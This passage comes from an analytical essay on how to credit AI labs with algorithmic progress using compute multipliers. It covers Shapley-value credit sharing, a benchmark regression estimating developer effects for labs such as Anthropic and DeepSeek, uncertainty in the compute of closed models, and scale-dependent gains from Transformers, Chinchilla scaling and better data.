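The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each method's contribution over every order in which the methods could have arrived. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. Compute multipliers multiply together, so the calculation uses their logarithms, which add. If A comes first, it contributes ln 2, or 0.693. If it comes second, it contributes ln 4 − ln 1.5, or 0.981. The average is 0.837, which gives a multiplier of e^0.837, or 2.31x. For B,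 the average of ln 1.5 and ln 2 is 0.549, which gives 1.73x. The product of the two multipliers is exactly 4x before rounding, and the months also add up to the correct total.

The rule also works when methods overlap. Suppose two methods fix the same weakness, so that each gives 2x alone and the pair still gives 2x. If each method is credited only with what it adds to the other, neither gets any credit, even though together they make training twice as efficient. The Shapley value gives each 1.41x, so the two multiply to 2x. Gundlach and colleagues found such overlap among the improvements they tested on small language models.

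The drawback is the number of training runs. For two techniques, a researcher needs to train four models, one with neither technique, one with each alone and one with both. Each further technique doubles the number of combinations, so the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 would need 131,072. Researchers can instead test a random sample of the orders in which techniques could be added, or treat all of a lab's techniques as one bundle. Bundling reduces the number of combinations to 32 for five labs, though that is still a lot of training runs near frontier scale.

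The Shapley value shares out credit rather than estimating what would have happened without a lab. If lab A's method disappeared and everything else stayed the same, the combined multiplier would drop from 4x to 1.5x. The loss is the full factor of 2.67, or 8.3 months, even though similar calculations for other labs would add up to more than the total. The last-added figure is therefore the better starting point for estimating how far one lab moved the frontier. It still assumes that nobody else would have found the method, so it needs a correction for later rediscovery by rivals.

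### Researchers who change employer

Anthropic's founders did some of their most influential work before the company existed. In 2020, while at OpenAI, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote a paper on scaling laws, which showed that a language model's loss falls predictably with more compute, data and parameters. The list by Cottier and colleagues includes this work. It also credits training on human preferences and the use of examples in prompts to papers that Amodei co-wrote. Crediting all three innovations to Anthropic because Amodei now runs it would include inventions from before its founding in 2021, and crediting them to both companies would count the same gains twice.

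Automatic records can contain this mistake. The citation database that Cottier and colleagues used attributed the 2012 network AlexNet to OpenAI. A journal had published a version of the AlexNet paper in 2017, when one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The original paper listed no company affiliation. Cottier and colleagues removed the entry from their data because it had more than 18,000 citations.

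The sensible rule is to credit the lab where the researchers did the work. This credits OpenAI with the early scaling laws and Anthropic with whatever the same people discovered later. But Anthropic's total does not measure the effect of founding the company. If these researchers had stayed at OpenAI, they would probably have made some of their later discoveries there, perhaps sooner because of OpenAI's computers, or later because they had no company of their own. Anthropic's total includes those discoveries, so it probably overstates how much the company's existence advanced the frontier through better methods.

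The scaling-law paper is also hard to value by training a model with and without it. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule replaced its advice on how to divide compute between model size and data in 2022. A test on a current model would attribute the gain to Chinchilla and none of it to the earlier work Chinchilla built on. Barnett's catalogue has the same limitation because it counts the compute behind each paper but not the research that led up to it.

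### Techniques that nobody published

Neither list contains an innovation from Anthropic, mainly because of secrecy. The company was also only two years old at the time of the 2023 list. Barnett's catalogue leaves out methods that closed labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed and used only in their own models. Cottier and colleagues excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 because too little information about them was public. They also dropped one technique, restarting a training run from an earlier point when the loss suddenly rises, because they suspected that many developers used it without reporting it.

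A list compiled by outsiders therefore favours labs that publish. If two labs were equally inventive but only one released its methods, that lab would be credited with many techniques and the other with almost none. Outsiders could also credit an open lab with inventing a technique that a closed lab had been using for a year before the open lab published it.

Anthropic could avoid much of this problem because it knows which methods it uses and can train models without them. But its staff might not know whether another closed lab had one of these methods earlier. Outsiders can't test a secret technique by training Anthropic's models without it, but they can look for its effects in the performance of the models trained with it.

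## Estimating each developer's efficiency from benchmark data

A regression can test for those effects in many labs at once. It compares the test scores of hundreds of models, adjusts for each model's training compute and release date, and attributes part of the remaining difference to the company that made the model. This part is called the developer effect. Mertens and colleagues estimated it using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, to find out whether leading developers have a "secret sauce". The method doesn't require a list of each lab's techniques, so it works even when labs keep them secret.

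### The regression

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with a correction for lucky guesses. For model i, released in period t by developer j, the equation is

ln(y_i / (1 − y_i)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

The left side is the score y_i in log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1 and 88% has 2, so the same step in log-odds adds fewer percentage points near the top. On the right, c_i is training compute, and β_c is the gain in log-odds from ten times more compute. The period effect δ_t is shared progress, the developer effect ν_j is the company's advantage, and ε_i is the remainder for the individual model.

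Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, developed the idea behind this equation. They examined 77 models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Within a family, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families got much more capability than others from the same compute. Mertens and colleagues studied these differences, which Ruan and colleagues had worked around because their aim was to predict how larger models would perform.

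To turn a developer effect into a compute multiplier, we ask how much compute a baseline developer would need for the same score. The baseline here is a group of small developers. A lab with effect ν and compute c matches a baseline developer with compute M × c when

β_c log₁₀(M × c) = β_c log₁₀(c) + ν

The terms in c cancel, which leaves β_c log₁₀(M) = ν, and so

M = 10^(ν / β_c)

The same formula converts period and model effects into compute multiples. In the main regression β_c is 0.789, so an effect of 0.789 is equivalent to 10x the training compute, and an effect of 0.24 to about 2x.

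### Shared progress and company advantages

The effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692 relative to the first, October 2022 to September 2023. That converts to 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5x. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so shared progress is roughly 3.5x a year, close to the 3x that Epoch AI uses for the main phase of training. However, all of the gain came by the middle period, whose effect converts to 7.8x, slightly more than the last period's.

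The developer effects vary much more. In this table, the multipliers and 95% ranges follow from the published coefficients and standard errors:

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Multiplier over small developers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61x | 41x–92x |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60x | 37x–99x |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23x | 9x–57x |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13x | 0.2x–950x |
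| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10x | 0.2x–550x |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 8.7x | 0.2x–380x |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7.0x | 2.3x–22x |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2x | 2.0x–19x |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8x | 1.0x–23x |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3x | 0.6x–8.2x |

Surprisingly, Nvidia and Microsoft lead this ranking. Both released small models that learned a good deal from larger ones. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is a cut-down version of a bigger Nvidia model. The 10^21.4 FLOP recorded for it would cover only about 100 billion tokens of training at its size, and excludes the compute used to train the bigger model. Mertens and colleagues count the use of such "teacher" models as part of a company's sauce. That is reasonable for measuring who makes good small models with little compute, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to who could train the best model with a given amount of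 compute.

Models from the same company also differ greatly, so a single release is a poor guide to a lab's general efficiency. Among the ten major developers, after allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a mathematics test, the ratio is 186x.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. From the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, to the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute contributed +2.9, more than the entire increase, while shared progress contributed +0.7, the company effect +0.3 and the model effect −1.3. Proprietary techniques matter considerably more away from the frontier, according to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview with co-author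 Neil Thompson. Among major developers, the smallest amount of compute used to reach a score of about 15% fell 50-fold, and company advantages and shared progress contributed about equally to that fall.

### Anthropic's figure

Dividing Anthropic's effect of 0.740 by the compute coefficient of 0.789 gives 0.938, which corresponds to a multiplier of 10^0.938, or 8.7x. At G = 4.1, that would be 18 months of progress relative to small developers. But the effect has a standard error of 0.663, so its 95% range is 0.740 ± 1.96 × 0.663, or −0.56 to 2.04. This corresponds to multipliers from 0.2x to 380x, or from about 14 months behind small developers to more than four years ahead of them. The range also ignores uncertainty in the compute coefficient, which has a standard error of 0.192.

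The three labs with the widest ranges, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, all train very large closed models. To estimate their effects, the regression must extend the small developers' scaling curve to far more compute than those developers use. If the curve were slightly flatter, the regression would attribute much more of Claude's score to Anthropic, and if it were slightly steeper, almost none. Microsoft and Nvidia have many small models in the data, so their effects depend much less on the slope.

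Anthropic also has few models in the data. Mertens and colleagues normally gave a company its own effect if it had more than three models and at least one scored above 30%. They included Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI even if they did not meet this rule, because they make well-known, high-performing models. If Anthropic had three models, and these varied as much as other major developers' models with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, their average would be uncertain by a factor of about 5 in either direction, even if the scaling curve were known perfectly.

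Small developers are a poor yardstick for the frontier anyway. Comparing Anthropic with DeepSeek is more informative, because both made models that competed near the top. The difference between their effects, divided by the compute coefficient, gives Anthropic's multiplier relative to DeepSeek. Mertens and colleagues published coefficients for three samples in which both companies appear:

| Models in the regression | Compute coefficient | Anthropic's effect minus DeepSeek's | Multiplier | Months at G = 4.1 |
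|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 | 0.740 − 0.282 = 0.458 | 3.8x | 11.4 |
| 122 from major developers | 0.885 | −0.964 + 1.160 = 0.196 | 1.7x | 4.3 |
| The larger 61 of those | 0.467 | 2.612 − 2.434 = 0.178 | 2.4x | 7.5 |

Anthropic is ahead in all three samples, by about 11, 4 and 7 months. The 1.7x also matches Epoch AI's earlier guess that DeepSeek was six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. The agreement is encouraging, but the samples overlap, so they are not independent measurements. The published table also lacks the covariances needed to calculate a proper confidence interval for the difference.

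Other results change far more from sample to sample. In the regression on all models, Nvidia is seven times as efficient as Anthropic. In the regression on the 61 larger models, Nvidia is the baseline, and the formula implies that Anthropic is about 390,000 times as efficient as Nvidia, which can't be right. Shared progress over the whole period is 7.5x for all models, 2.2x for the major developers and 51x for their larger models.

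Anthropic could lead DeepSeek without having moved the frontier. OpenAI and xAI have larger effects than Anthropic in all three samples. Anthropic's multiplier relative to OpenAI is 0.83x, 0.88x and 0.57x in the three samples, which puts it about 1 to 5 months behind. The errors are too large to take such small differences seriously, but at face value they would mean that Anthropic's methods added nothing to the best available efficiency.

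### Who gets credit for a published method

The regression divides progress into shared and private parts, and it counts a published invention as shared. Suppose labs A and B each find a 2x method. A publishes its method and everyone adopts it within the same period, while B keeps its own secret. Shared progress is 2x. A is no more efficient than the small developers who copied it, so its developer effect converts to 1x and zero months. B's converts to 2x and 5.9 months, even though A's method improved every lab's models, including B's.

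The developer effect therefore measures how far a lab is ahead of others, not how much it contributed to the field. This matters when comparing Anthropic with DeepSeek. DeepSeek released V3's weights and described its methods in detail, including a new way to spread work evenly among the parts of a mixture-of-experts model. Conventional methods add a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead makes overloaded parts less likely to receive work and idle parts more likely to. Any lab that adopted this method reduced DeepSeek's measured advantage. Anthropic published much less about how it trains Claude, so it kept more of its advantage until its private methods spread.

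Open labs probably lose credit in another way too. Most of the 809 models come from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 770 of the models there derive from 211 base models. Many small developers fine-tuned models released by larger companies. A small developer's version of Llama contains most of Meta's innovations, yet the regression counts it towards the baseline, so Meta is compared partly with models built using its own methods. A company that keeps its weights private doesn't have this problem.

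Even a real advantage may not come from better algorithms. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that, for compute efficiency in general, benchmark results alone cannot separate algorithmic improvements from better data. Better data counts toward a compute multiplier as defined here. Counting gains from training on questions that resemble the test is harder to justify, because such training raises the MMLU-Pro score without an equal gain elsewhere. The regression attributes those gains to the developer as well.

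### The compute of closed models

Because the equation uses logarithms, overestimating a company's compute by some factor underestimates its multiplier by the same factor. If Anthropic used half as much compute for every Claude model as the study assumes, its multiplier would double, as long as the scaling curve stayed the same.

The study calculates compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Closed labs publish neither number, so the study uses estimates from LifeArchitect.AI, the website of the independent analyst Alan D. Thompson (not the study's co-author). Thompson (2026) says the estimates combine prices, benchmark scores, available chips, rumours and private contacts with labs. He says an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means a range of about 1 to 3 trillion, or 4 trillion on a more cautious view. The token count is also uncertain, and its first estimate depends on the parameter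 estimate, so an error in the parameter estimate can increase the error in the token count.

Some of the parameter estimates have proved accurate. In February 2025, Thompson estimated that xAI's Grok-3 had 3 trillion parameters, and xAI's chief executive confirmed the figure nine months later. Other estimates are harder to check. Thompson lists 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a method based on how many obscure facts a model knows gives about 720 billion, with a range from 241 billion to 2.1 trillion.

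Thompson's estimates use benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro, so they are circular in the same way as Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If efficient methods make Claude look larger than it is, the regression underestimates Anthropic's efficiency. Using Epoch AI's figures instead would not help, because its estimate for Claude 3 Opus also comes from benchmark scores.

The study overestimates DeepSeek V3's training compute. Its figure of 10^25.8 FLOP is what the formula yields for all 671 billion parameters, and it is 18 times higher than the earlier figure of 3.3 × 10^24, which is based on active parameters. The regression therefore makes V3 look 18 times less efficient than it was. If DeepSeek had five models in the data and only V3 had this error, correcting it would raise the company's multiplier by a factor of 18^(1/5), or 1.8. That alone would cancel Anthropic's 1.7x lead among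 the major developers. The estimate of Claude's compute may be too high for the same reason, but outsiders don't know how many of its parameters are active.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely. The study uses 10^27.6 FLOP, about 62 times Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10^25. Estimates based on the hardware fall in between. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so even the largest cluster running at full speed for the longest time would supply only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, the range is 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who thinks a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. The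 study's figure is four times that much compute, and Josh You estimates that OpenAI has about 500,000 chips in total.

An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would also explain its strange model effect. The drop of 1.3 in log-odds implies that GPT-4.5 was 44 times less efficient, relative to its maker's other models, than Llama 2 70B had been. An estimate several tens of times too high would produce roughly that gap.

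With 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the same compute coefficient, the contribution of scaling falls from 2.9 to 2.0, which is about 80% of the rise in log-odds. With Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, it falls to 1.5, or about 60%. Compute would still be the largest factor, but it would no longer explain the whole increase.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimated closed models, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. Scaling then accounts for 1.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds since Llama 2 70B, again about 80%. But this calculation uses an inflated compute figure for V3. Counting only active parameters, V3 took about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and scaling accounts for just 0.5 of the rise. The remaining 1.3 or so would represent an efficiency gain of about 50x. The exact number would change if one corrected every mixture-of-experts model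 and reran the regression. Still, methods account for a much larger share of progress in this comparison, the best-documented one at the frontier in the data, than in the headline result.

### Reasoning models

The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute while answering and the data do not record how much. Comparing them by training compute alone would make their training look more efficient than it was. When Mertens and colleagues included them, the overall shares attributed to compute, company and shared progress stayed the same. Scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

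The omission matters more for recent comparisons between labs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the training methods behind reasoning models reduce the pretraining compute needed for a given performance by roughly 10x. In its example, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new kind of post-training. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding. A 10x gain equals 19.6 months at G = 4.1, more than the whole estimated gap between Anthropic and small developers. Epoch AI calls the 10x figure a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

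Excluding reasoning models does not entirely remove their influence. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 reasoning models to train V3, which noticeably improved V3's reasoning. V3 remains in the sample, so some of the benefit of reasoning methods appears as an advantage of DeepSeek or of V3 itself.

### How well the results hold up

Mertens and colleagues tried several other versions of the regression. They changed the shape of the curve that links compute to scores, replaced the three periods with quarters or a smooth monthly trend, and added companies such as IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the list of major developers. The estimated company advantages remained similar. These tests make it less likely that the results depend on, say, one company having released most of its models late in a period. But the tests all use largely the same compute estimates, so they can't detect errors in those estimates.

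The compute coefficient was 0.642 in the first period. It was 0.128 higher than that in the second period and 0.160 higher in the third, but neither increase was statistically significant. Model size seems to matter more. Among the major developers, the coefficient is 1.096 for models with less than the median compute and 0.467 for those with more. Ten times more compute therefore appears to have raised scores much less among large models, but the main regression fits a single slope to models of all sizes.

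The regression also uses the same slope for every company, so it assumes that a lab's multiplier is the same for a small model as for a frontier model. Mertens and colleagues had too few models per company to test this assumption. Ruan and colleagues' equation gives each model family its own slope. If Anthropic's scaling curve is steeper than DeepSeek's, Anthropic's lead grows with training compute, and an average over models of different sizes understates that lead at the frontier.

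## Why one technique may have no single multiplier

One technique may have no single multiplier because its benefit, like a lab's lead, can grow with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that a few inventions account for most of the past decade's efficiency gains, and that these inventions improve efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones. If they are right, a technique's multiplier means little unless we know how much compute the developer used and which older method the technique replaced.

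### Small experiments with old and new methods

Gundlach and colleagues began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Without SwiGLU, a newer formula for part of the calculation in each layer, the model needed 1.17x as much compute. Without rotary encoding, a way of representing the order of the tokens, it needed 1.44x as much. Rescaling the numbers after each layer instead of before it raised the requirement to 1.87x, and using an older learning rate schedule raised it to less than 1.05x. When they reversed all four changes at once, the model needed only 1.33x as much compute.

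They also noticed that papers introducing a technique report much larger gains than later papers that test it against others. The disagreement over Muon suggested the same pattern.

They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see how the gains change with compute. The gap between a modern Transformer and one built in the style of 2017 stayed roughly constant, but the LSTM fell further behind as compute increased. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on any earlier one. In the November 2025 version of the study, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16. At G = 4.1, switching from the LSTM to the modern Transformer is therefore worth 15.7 months at the smaller scale and 27.7 months at the larger. A later revision of the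 study raises the 6.3x figure to 7.9x.

The reason is the shape of the scaling curves. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each type of network with

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove and α sets how quickly the rest falls as compute C increases. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs an amount C′ that is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.388. The multiplier is C′ / C, so

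M is proportional to C^0.388

Every tenfold increase in compute thus makes the Transformer's multiplier about 2.4 times larger, which adds 7.6 months, without anyone inventing anything.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is where the long-run trend in notable models stood in 2025, though the largest runs used far more. At that scale, the fitted curves make the modern Transformer about 10,000x more compute-efficient than the LSTM. They added another 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, based on other people's papers, for a total of 21,400x. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 846, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes nearly 10. Together these make up the 91% mentioned earlier, which is a share of the total's logarithm and so also a share of the months. The two changes supply 77 of about 85 months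 of progress.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar view after reviewing published models and running tests on a small version of GPT-2. Three techniques that help at any scale gave 3.5x together, compared with 10x to 50x or more for the Transformer in large models. Josephson also describes multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. It seemed to offer little when researchers first tested it in 2019, because their small models had memory to spare. It became important once models grew, although its training multiplier is still about 1x.

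Other techniques prevent large training runs from failing. If the old methods stop improving at some scale, no amount of extra compute will let them match the new ones. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier then has no finite value.

### The Chinchilla correction

The second large change was in how developers divide a given amount of compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper recommended putting most of any increase into size. With ten times as much compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced the 2020 paper's error to its small test models, its omission of some parameters from the count, and a poorly chosen setting for the start of training.

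With 10^23 FLOP, the 2020 rule calls for a model of about 222 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. On the loss formula that Gundlach and colleagues take from the Chinchilla paper, the best choice is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. A developer using that balance could match the first model with roughly a seventh of the compute. In small runs the two rules lead to nearly equal results, as these values from their formula show:

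| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier of the Chinchilla rule | Months at G = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.07x | 0.6 |
| 10^20 | 1.2x | 1.7 |
| 10^23 | 7.3x | 16.9 |
| 10^24 | 18x | 24.4 |

These figures assume that developers would have followed the old rule exactly. OpenAI did not, even with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, three times as much data as the rule recommends for its compute. By the same formula, the Chinchilla balance would have reduced the compute OpenAI needed by a factor of about 3, rather than the 11 implied by strict use of the old rule. The baseline for the Chinchilla gain is partly hypothetical, and DeepMind's real contribution at that scale was probably smaller than the table's figures imply.

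### Rankings that depend on scale

DeepMind's Chinchilla rule has a smaller multiplier than SwiGLU when measured at 10^18 FLOP, but a larger one than all the study's minor improvements combined when measured at 10^23 FLOP. A ranking of labs by total multiplier could therefore put DeepMind near the bottom or near the top, depending on the size of the test models.

Extrapolating to the 2025 scale produces a very unequal ranking, more so than counting inventions did. Google gets 57 months for the Transformer and DeepMind almost 20 for Chinchilla, while all other inventors share about eight months, some of which also belong to Google. Anthropic gets no months for either the Transformer or Chinchilla. This is weak evidence about its recent work, because the experiments cover techniques known by 2023 and include none of its private methods.

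Scale dependence also makes it harder to assign credit. The Transformer's multiplier rose after 2017 because OpenAI, Google and others paid for much larger training runs. Those runs would have achieved far less without the Transformer, which would have been a more modest improvement without them. The Shapley value could divide this joint gain by treating the extra compute as another contributor. But estimates of how far a lab's inventions moved the frontier usually attribute the whole gain to the inventor, including the part that came from other companies' spending.

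### Rapid progress or none, from the same history

A multiplier also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, even though the method never improves. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer is always 2x, so its growth rate is zero.

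In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes uses this dependence on scale to criticise estimates of rapid algorithmic progress. Suppose the industry had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, the usual statistical method would yield another 10x of algorithmic progress. Byrnes finds this confusing because the algorithms stayed the same.

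Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) estimates that the 21,400x gain from 2017 to 2025 shrinks to 155x when compute is held at 10^18 FLOP. That lowers the total from 85 months to 43, and most of what remains comes from the Transformer.

This matters for Amodei's rule, which credits a lab only for beating the industry trend. If that trend comes partly from old inventions becoming more valuable as compute grows, a lab that scales up quickly will appear to keep pace even if its researchers discover nothing, while a lab that keeps its training runs small could invent a lot and still fall behind.

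### Gains from data and from other labs' models

Byrnes and Beren Millidge also argue that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2, which has practically the same architecture and training setup but performs far worse. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Alibaba gave Qwen3 huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions of the kind that benchmarks contain. Millidge offers this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data to see which change matters more.

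The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an experiment much like this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* in September 2026. The experiment combined publicly known model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. The experimenters scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a multiplier of 12.0x, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7x.

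Multiplying these gives 44x, but the joint improvement was only about 15x over six years, or 1.57x a year. So once a developer has the new data, the new recipe gives a further multiplier of about 1.25. The experimenters describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. In terms of compute, though, the overlap is large. Converted to months of progress, the separate multipliers total 32 months and the joint multiplier is 23.

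The experiment is still much smaller than a frontier training run, and its result may not hold at that scale. The experimenters expect careful data selection to help small models most, since large models have room to learn from nearly everything. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a test at 10^19 FLOP cannot detect. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering data helps less as compute grows, until using all of it works best. The benefit of data improvements can thus shrink with scale, unlike that of the Transformer, which grows.

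Better data counts toward M as defined here, so none of this invalidates the multiplier. But a dataset's value depends heavily on the test. In the same experiment, the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the 2019 web data. This is probably because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of programming might have reversed the order. A lab that buys expert-written mathematics problems could have a large multiplier in mathematics and one close to 1 elsewhere.

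Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, raises a separate problem. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and took about 3% of the compute to train. That implies a multiplier of roughly 33x, or 30 months of progress. But Hugging Face made DistilBERT from BERT, which Google had already trained. The 33x leaves out Google's compute, and DistilBERT did not advance the frontier, because it was slightly worse than BERT.

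If a lab distils its own larger model, an analyst can correct the multiplier by adding the larger model's compute. If it distils a competitor's model, part of its apparent efficiency comes from the competitor's work, and outsiders usually cannot tell how much. DeepSeek, for example, is suspected of using OpenAI's outputs. Byrnes thinks distillation mainly explains why models have become cheaper to run, and does not estimate how much it has lowered the cost of training. For nanochat, the cheap replica of GPT-2, Byrnes guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8 to the 600-fold saving and improvements to the learning algorithm a factor of 5. Cheaper hardware and faster software would account for the rest.

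### Weaknesses in the sceptics' evidence

Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments by Gundlach and colleagues stopped below 10^17 FLOP, while their conclusions extend to 10^23, and describes this as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The slope measured in tiny models may change in larger ones.

Small errors in the slope also have large effects on the estimated gain. In their revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain by 2023 at 3,360x, down from 6,930x in the earlier version. When they varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% in each direction, keeping the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or from 53 to 89 months. The two big changes accounted for most of the gain across that range, so that conclusion is more robust than the total.

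The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap or even change the slope.

Another criticism is that the experiments cover few techniques. They test activation functions, position encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers, but not mixture-of-experts designs, data or reasoning. Newer methods such as Muon fall outside the period studied. The paper assumes a constant 2x gain for mixture of experts, while Forethought cites one study that estimates 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10^20. The two estimates differ widely, but within each study the gain increases with compute. Including more techniques could therefore make scale dependence more important.

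Critics also cite published models as evidence of large gains that the study missed. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matches two open model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of their compute. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a short passage. None of the techniques in the study obviously explains Gopher's advantage. It could reflect private know-how at DeepMind, which would support the idea of a lab multiplier. But Gopher also learned from about 20 times as much text from books, so the cause may again be data.

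The two sceptical arguments also conflict. Gundlach and colleagues come within a factor of 3.2 of the 22,000x gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, which seems to leave little of the gain for better data to explain. Part of the conflict comes from measurement. Gundlach and colleagues compare the loss of models trained on one dataset, so they could not have detected most benefits of better data, while Millidge is considering performance on useful tasks. Epoch AI thinks both explanations matter but is not sure that the numbers add up under either one. It also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

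There is good evidence that some multipliers change with scale, because the Chinchilla gain follows from widely accepted scaling formulas and the LSTM gap widens within the measured range. The exact size of the change at the frontier is mostly guesswork.

### Measuring often and at a stated scale

This problem arises mostly in comparisons across many years and many orders of magnitude, and is much smaller when a lab compares its methods with those of the previous year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers.

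In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 methods, they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to do as well. The gain is

10^26 / (3 × 10^25) = 3.3x

which Davidson rounds to 3x. The company could instead test the new methods at the 2025 scale. Trained with 10^25 FLOP, they match what the old methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain is

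(2.5 × 10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5x

The unrounded gains convert to 10.2 and 7.8 months. Davidson prefers the lower figure because the essay is about whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves while compute stayed almost fixed. Then a new method would not benefit from larger training runs.

The higher figure is the right measure of how far a lab moved the frontier. The company actually trained its new model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and without the new methods that run would have produced a model 10.2 months less advanced. The example therefore has two correct multipliers that measure different things, and a lab that publishes one should state the scale at which it applies.

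We can also calculate how fast the gap between the two figures grows. If M grows in proportion to C^b, Davidson's numbers imply a b of about 0.26. When compute grows at the rate G for t months, M grows by a factor of G^(b × t/12), which converts to b × t months. The gap is then 0.8 months after a quarter, 3.1 months after a year and 25 months after eight years. With the higher b of 0.388 from the LSTM comparison, the gap after a year is 4.7 months. An uncertainty of three to five months is tolerable compared with the errors in the regression on benchmark data, whose range for Anthropic spans more than five years.

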